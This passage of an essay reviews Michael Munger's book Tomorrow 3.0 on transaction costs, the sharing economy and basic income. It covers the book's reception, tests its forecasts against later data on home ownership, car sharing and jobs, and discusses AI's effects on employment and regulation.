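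Munger's argument against rules that protect taxis is stronger. Several places have considered making Uber passengers wait at least 30 minutes for a car so that taxis can compete. For a passenger who values her time at $20 an hour, a 30-minute wait wastes $10. A $10 tax would deter her just as much, but the city would collect the money. Munger would rather see taxis improve. He sees the same motive in an 1896 Pennsylvania bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Its supporters cited public safety, but Munger thinks they wanted to save jobs that depended on horses.

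In an interview for Reason's *Will the Future Have No Work or Just Less Work?*, Munger argued that laws meant to preserve existing jobs make the disruption faster and larger. This is true of a law that makes a cashier more expensive than a kiosk. It is less convincing for a ruling that Uber must treat its drivers as employees, because that raises Uber's own costs. Hobart's claim that such lawsuits will only delay the change is more plausible.

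### What a basic income would replace, and who would pay

Munger's publisher says a basic income "will be required" by the revolution, but Munger supported one long before the book. *Basic Income Is Not an Obligation* (Munger 2012) distinguishes libertarian destinations from libertarian directions. A truly libertarian state could pay a basic income only out of voluntary donations. But cash with fewer conditions would waste less than existing welfare and leave recipients freer, so Munger considers it a step in the right direction.

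*thinking big* (2017), a blog by an EconTalk listener, summarises Munger's two reasons for supporting a basic income. Some people will lose their work through no fault of their own, and the United States already has an inefficient basic income, spread over food stamps, public housing and many other programmes. In the abstract of a later article, Munger proposes replacing the existing subsidies, transfers and benefits in kind with a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is below a certain level. He argues that this would cost less and still give people more money.

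The two reasons have opposite effects on cost, because reforming today's welfare system would save money while the revolution would make the new system more expensive. According to a reader's summary of the book's last chapter, Munger counts about 126 anti-poverty programmes, which cost roughly $14,000 a year for each poor person. If the government gave poor people that money directly, many would probably be better off. But if automation doubled their number, the same budget would provide only $7,000 each.

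It is also unclear which programmes a basic income would replace. One reviewer lists Social Security, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and perhaps Medicare (public health insurance for older people). The listener was unsure about Social Security and Medicare. This matters because a fixed payment is a poor substitute for insurance when someone needs an expensive operation. Munger recognises that people without jobs will need a source of health care and that they cannot rent it.

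The same reviewer puts the payment at perhaps $20,000 a year per person, but Munger's summaries of the proposal give no amount. Kling uses the same figure in his own illustration in *Mike Munger and Russ Roberts on the Basic Income Grant*, which combines a $20,000 grant with a 20 per cent tax on all income. Someone who earns $80,000 owes $16,000 in tax and so receives $4,000 on balance, while at $100,000 the tax and the grant cancel out. A grant to everyone can therefore be equivalent to a payment that shrinks as earnings rise.

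Kling's example explains how a grant works, but his figures would not balance a budget. If everyone receives the grant, the tax needed to pay for it is:

tax rate = grant ÷ average income

Personal income in the United States averaged about $54,000 per head in 2018, so a $20,000 grant would have needed a tax of about 37 per cent, on top of taxes for other purposes. If average income fell by a third, the rate would rise to about 56 per cent. But if prices also halved, a $10,000 grant would buy as much as $20,000 had before, and the rate would be only 28 per cent. Munger's plan is therefore affordable if prices fall faster than incomes, but very hard to fund if drills get cheaper while rent and medicine do not.

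Munger has no firm answer to the problem of a shrinking tax base. He expects governments to look for new revenue to survive, but he admits that sharing is hard to tax and that a free tool library produces nothing to tax. He has suggested the Alaska Permanent Fund as a possible model. Alaska invests part of its income from natural resources and pays residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. That avoids taxing wages, but the dividend is far too little to live on, and most states have much less oil. Munger thinks there are worse options than switching to a basic income, and that we will almost certainly end up with one of them.

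### What people would do all day

Even a generous basic income would not replace everything a job provides. In the book, Munger writes that "People do not really need jobs as much as they need an identity" and something to form communities around. He points out that modern jobs are only about 200 years old, and that before then people pieced together a living from several sources. They might do so again, for example by making pickles at home and having Uber deliver them, which would earn them some money and make them known for something.

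In January 2017 Munger told EconTalk that "Jobs are overrated". Econlib (2017) welcomed the idea that people might one day describe themselves by their gardens, children or volunteering. One reader expected people to "drink beer and play video games" instead. Hobart thinks a basic income should benefit people who feel free to care for others, study or make art, but that those who see it as an unearned handout will suffer. Munger agrees that people will have to find new meaning in their lives, and he does not claim that a basic income would make this easier.

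## How the book was received and how its predictions have fared

Most reviewers of *Tomorrow 3.0* already shared Munger's faith in markets, and nearly all recommended the book. *What's Driving the New Economy*, which Ryan Young wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, is typical. Young saw lower transaction costs as the next step in the progress that has enriched people since 1800. He expected them to make life cheaper for nearly everyone, though he thought it was too early to see all the consequences.

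In *Read Tomorrow 3.0!*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2018) wrote that the book is also a theory of property rights, because it explains why people bother to own things. But the book does not explain why property rights exist, since a company that rents out drills needs the law to protect its ownership just as much as a household does.

Pamela Hobart praised the book but doubted that the revolution was inevitable. Her most original objection is that governments might introduce a basic income too early. On-demand rental starts as a luxury and gets cheaper as more people use it. If governments introduce a basic income before prices fall, they will probably set it too low to pay for such services, and the platforms will lose customers they need. This would matter only if people without jobs were a large part of the market.

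Andrew McGinnis of the Acton Institute, which promotes free markets from a religious standpoint, declines to judge the forecasts. In Religion & Liberty Online's *In the year 2100, we’re all renters*, he writes that a long mortgage can feel much like rent. He adds that Christians, who think of people as stewards of what belongs to God, may find a world of renters less strange than others do.

Munger also discussed the book on EconTalk, on Reason's podcast and at a Cato Institute event, and a Moscow journal translated the first chapter. The publisher counts 65 citations, but academic journals seem to have largely ignored the book. One exception is a 2020 review in a food systems journal, in which Rolf Mueller, an agricultural economist at Kiel, called it one of the best books on its subject.

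Mueller praised the book but pointed out a precedent that Munger had missed. In the mid-1950s Erich Geiersberger, a Bavarian radio journalist, noticed that German family farms owned too much machinery for their size. He designed "machine banks", through which a farmer could hire out a spare manure spreader to a neighbour who had none. They ran on telephones and a printed price list, spread to other European countries, and still exist. The machine banks undermine Munger's claim to novelty more than the bazaar does, because these farmers were already trading in excess capacity. They also suggest that expensive machines and a close community matter as much as an app.

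Mueller called Munger's claim that every cost is a transaction cost to the buyer a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for a statement that seems profound only because it has two meanings, one trivial and the other false. He also objected that the book doesn't discuss privacy law. Platforms create trust by collecting personal data, but people may not like what else they do with it. Rules such as the European Union's data protection regulation can protect users, but complying with them is itself a transaction cost.

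A blogger who had once driven a taxi admired Uber for getting cabs to theatregoers in the rain, but doubted that Munger's third revolution ranks with the agricultural and industrial ones. The blogger thought that most people want to settle in one place and will keep owning homes, and that a basic income has no chance politically. On Goodreads, Otto Lehto agreed with Munger that those who lose out would need help, but thought that explaining so large a change by transaction costs alone was perhaps too narrow.

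Critics of platform work mostly argued about the same companies as Munger without engaging with him. In an excerpt from her 2020 book *After the Gig* published by Porchlight Books, the sociologist Juliet Schor writes that Uber, Lyft and Airbnb have been exposed for poverty wages, disrupted neighbourhoods and higher carbon emissions. Lehdonvirta, in *Review of Juliet Schor (2020). After the gig*, describes "sharing" as a label that rental sites and gig apps gave themselves in the early 2010s and that journalists briefly believed. This does little to weaken Munger's argument, since he says himself that most sharing is renting. Schor's criticism of wages is harder for him to answer, because his case for Uber rests mainly on the benefits to passengers and drivers' freedom to choose their hours.

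### Would renters defend their freedom?

In his Econlib review, Kling recommended the book for economics courses, because students who spend their time shifting curves on graphs can lose sight of how people cooperate. He also noted that many people in the early United States thought it wise to let only men with property vote. If companies came to own most homes and cars, he asked, would citizens who rented everything defend their liberty less and depend too much on whoever could refuse them a home or a ride?

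Kling answered that farming made people dependent on strangers, and that industry and city life made them more so. Each time, people developed rules and customs that let them rely on one another and still choose for themselves. Many of these came from private business, as when payment moved from cash to cheques, cards and phones. Kling therefore expects a society of renters to need more rules, but thinks competing private bodies will supply most of them without more state coercion.

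The first half of this answer is persuasive. More than half of Swiss households rent their homes, and citizens vote on national questions several times a year. But Swiss law also limits rent increases and evictions, so tenants' protection does not come from private institutions alone.

Payments are a poor example for Kling because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, although no court had convicted it of anything. Competition does not help a customer when every large competitor makes the same decision. Commenters on Kling's blog post about the review, *Mike Munger’s latest book*, raised similar cases. One observed that an unpopular customer may be unable to rent a web server, and asked what would happen if the same were true of transport and shelter. Another mentioned health insurance, where the public wanted laws to make insurers cover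 people who were already ill.

A third reader asked how people without cars would escape a hurricane. The danger is that everyone would need a car at once. Suppose 1,000 households normally have no more than 100 cars on the road at any moment. On an ordinary day, they could in principle share 100 cars. In an evacuation, 900 of them would have no car. Surge pricing can bring out more drivers, but it can't supply cars that don't exist. A spare car is partly a form of insurance, and the hours it spends parked are a poor measure of that insurance's value.

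### Forecasts for 2100 and forecasts for now

Munger's boldest forecast is that ownership will come to seem archaic by the end of the century. He gives no separate date for his prediction that very few people under 30 will have driving licences or jobs. Some reviewers expected change sooner. Brennan thought people would own very little "in the near future", and Hobart thought the new economy was "right around the corner for most of us". Those predictions already look wrong. Readers can so far check only whether things are moving in the direction Munger predicted, but he dates the start of the revolution to 1997, so some movement should be visible.

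The figures below come from the Census Bureau for homes, the Federal Highway Administration for vehicles, the Bureau of Labor Statistics for jobs, and the two companies' own reports.

| Measure | 2018 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| American households that own their home | 64% | 65% (2025) |
| Registered motor vehicles in the United States | 274 million | 285 million (2023) |
| Uber trips and deliveries worldwide | 5.2 billion | more than 13 billion (2025) |
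| Airbnb nights and experiences booked worldwide | 250 million | more than 500 million (2025) |
| American payroll jobs | 149 million | more than 158 million (2025) |

Uber and Airbnb have more than doubled in size, so Munger was right that people would pay for their services. But Americans have about as many vehicles per person as before, and slightly more of them own their homes. People seem to use the platforms in addition to owning cars and homes.

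Munger also predicted that "the quantity of items actually in circulation will plummet". According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, Americans bought over a third more durable goods in 2024 than in 2018, after adjusting for price changes. Part of that increase reflects better electronics, which statisticians count as more goods, but purchases have not collapsed. Developers have also kept building self-storage sites.

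The decline in driving licences among young Americans gives his forecast limited support. The University of Michigan researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle found that 92 per cent of Americans aged 20 to 24 had a licence in 1983, compared with 77 per cent in 2014. Most of that fall happened before Uber existed, and by 2018 the share had recovered to about 80 per cent. If it now fell at the average rate from 1983 to 2018, about half of the age group would still have licences in 2100, so the decline would have to speed up for "very few" to come true.

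One of Kling's readers thought driverless cars would change everything, because an Uber passenger pays for a driver as well as a car. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, gave about 14 million rides in 2025. That was roughly a thousandth of Uber's total, but several times as many as Waymo gave the year before.

### Drills, dresses and cars by the hour

Munger's analysis helps explain which rentals have done well. According to Mueller, the book sorts goods in a table by how much spare capacity they have and how far a middleman can reduce the cost of exchanging them. The "sweet spot" is a valuable good that stands idle and is hard to rent now but could be made easier to rent. A spare flat fits. Drills are not valuable enough, and this was apparent before the book came out. Sarah Kessler reported in *Fast Company* in 2015 that several start-ups for lending tools and other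 goods between neighbours had closed. People liked the idea, but few of them borrowed anything.

Clothing rental has had mixed results. Rent the Runway, which rents out designer dresses, went public in 2021. Its shares lost nearly all their value, and in 2025 the company gave its lenders majority ownership to reduce its debts. Nuuly, a rental service owned by the retailer Urban Outfitters, had more than 300,000 subscribers that year and made a profit. Both companies own the clothes they rent out, which is closer to Hobart's prediction of large firms with big stocks of goods than to Munger's hope that people would earn money from their own wardrobes.

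Vinted, a site where people sell each other used clothes, grew much faster and took in more than €800 million in 2024. Lower transaction costs made it easier to own clothes for a while and then sell them, which competes directly with renting.

Car sharing has struggled, though cars should be the best case for Munger's argument after homes. Getaround, which let Americans rent out their own cars, closed its American business in February 2025. Its larger rival Turo survived but gave up its plan to sell shares to the public. Zipcar, which rents cars by the hour, left Britain at the end of 2025.

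The cost of a ride helps explain why people keep their cars. The American Automobile Association estimates that a new car driven 15,000 miles a year costs about $11,600 annually. At $2.50 a mile, that would pay for about 4,600 miles by Uber. The break-even point is lower, because a car that is driven less costs less to run. Someone who makes a few short trips a week in a city with expensive parking may save money by not owning a car, but a suburban commuter will not.

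One Goodreads reader reports that Munger saw Uber as a greater threat to Amazon than to taxis, because it could make renting easier than buying. So far Uber has hurt taxis more. It took a large part of their trade, while Amazon's yearly sales rose from $233 billion in 2018 to $638 billion in 2024. Uber now delivers shopping, but much of it is food, which has to be bought rather than rented.

### Jobs and artificial intelligence

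There is no sign yet that cheaper rental is making work scarce. Employment in the United States has grown since the book appeared, and the unemployment rate in 2025 was a little above 4 per cent. Platforms have not replaced ordinary jobs either. Estimates of the share of workers who rely on platforms for their income range from 0.5 to 5 per cent, depending on the country and the method.

The main worry about jobs now comes from AI, which the book does not directly mention, as one Goodreads reader noted in 2023. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread job losses. Jed Kolko, interviewed by EconoFact (2026), likewise said that jobs, places and people affected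 by AI are mostly doing no differently from others.

The two findings are compatible, because a large effect on a small group barely changes the total. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 0.4 per cent.

Even if these losses grow, they would not confirm Munger's theory, in which jobs disappear mainly because transaction costs fall. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a different fear, that AI will replace human intellect across many fields. A program that drafts a contract or writes code reduces the cost of producing the service, as Crompton's machine reduced the cost of producing yarn. Under the narrower definition of transaction costs, which Munger needs to distinguish his revolutions, much of this change belongs to the second revolution.

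The two theories also differ on who suffers. Munger expected people who could not program to be most at risk, and his example of success is a young woman who learned to code on her phone. But software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and beginners seem to be having the hardest time in such work, so someone who took his advice in 2018 may now have worse prospects than a plumber.

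AI has also revived the argument for a basic income. Ma (2026), in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*, reports that the economist Nouriel Roubini expects AI to lead to a basic income or to "some form of socialism". Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, objects that the country cannot afford a new benefit for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven’t yet seen". Bourne works at the Cato Institute, which hosted Munger's book, so free-market economists do not agree about the remedy either. No country has replaced its welfare programmes with a basic income, so the taxi-driving blogger's political forecast has held up so far.

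AI could still support the part of Munger's argument about exchange. In *The Coasean singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect transaction costs to fall dramatically when people send AI agents to search and negotiate for them in digital markets. An agent could find Munger a drill, compare prices and check the owner's reviews without taking up any of his time. That would solve triangulation, but somebody would still have to carry the drill to his house, so he would still face the cost of transfer.

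### What Munger has said about AI

Munger's remarks on AI have been mostly about regulation. In late 2023 he interviewed Thierer for *Permissionless Innovation*, an episode of his podcast, The Answer Is Transaction Costs. He described a proposal by his son Kevin, a political scientist, to bar chatbots from calling themselves "I" so that people would not confuse them with humans. Munger did not endorse the idea, and asked Thierer about the wider movement to slow AI down.

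Thierer preferred labels that identify machine-made content, and doubted that any one country could hold the technology back. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had released the largest openly available language model that summer, and within about two months a laboratory run by the United Arab Emirates had released one more than twice the size. Munger argued against a world authority for AI, which some people think is needed, on the grounds that a single world government would be more repressive. He described his position as "a presumption in favor of liberty", which good evidence could overturn.

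Munger also complained that American regulators were turning from police officers into building inspectors. Police punish people who break known rules and leave everyone else alone, whereas an inspector arrives when the building is finished, and the builder cannot be sure beforehand that it will pass. The comparison fairly describes why prior approval is burdensome. But cities inspect buildings because a collapse kills people who had no say in the matter, and a fine afterwards cannot undo that. Trial and error works well for apps because most failures do little harm. Whether it suits AI depends on how bad the worst errors could be, which Munger's comparison leaves out.

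More recently, The Answer Is Transaction Costs has covered Adam Smith and the economics of ransomware. When the Society of Professional Economists interviewed Munger for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations* in 2026, he returned to the paradox that platforms may let ordinary firms shrink while growing enormous themselves. He also criticised economists for defending free trade on the basis of its total gains and paying too little attention to the people who lose from it. He said that trade makes it possible for everyone to be better off but does not guarantee it.
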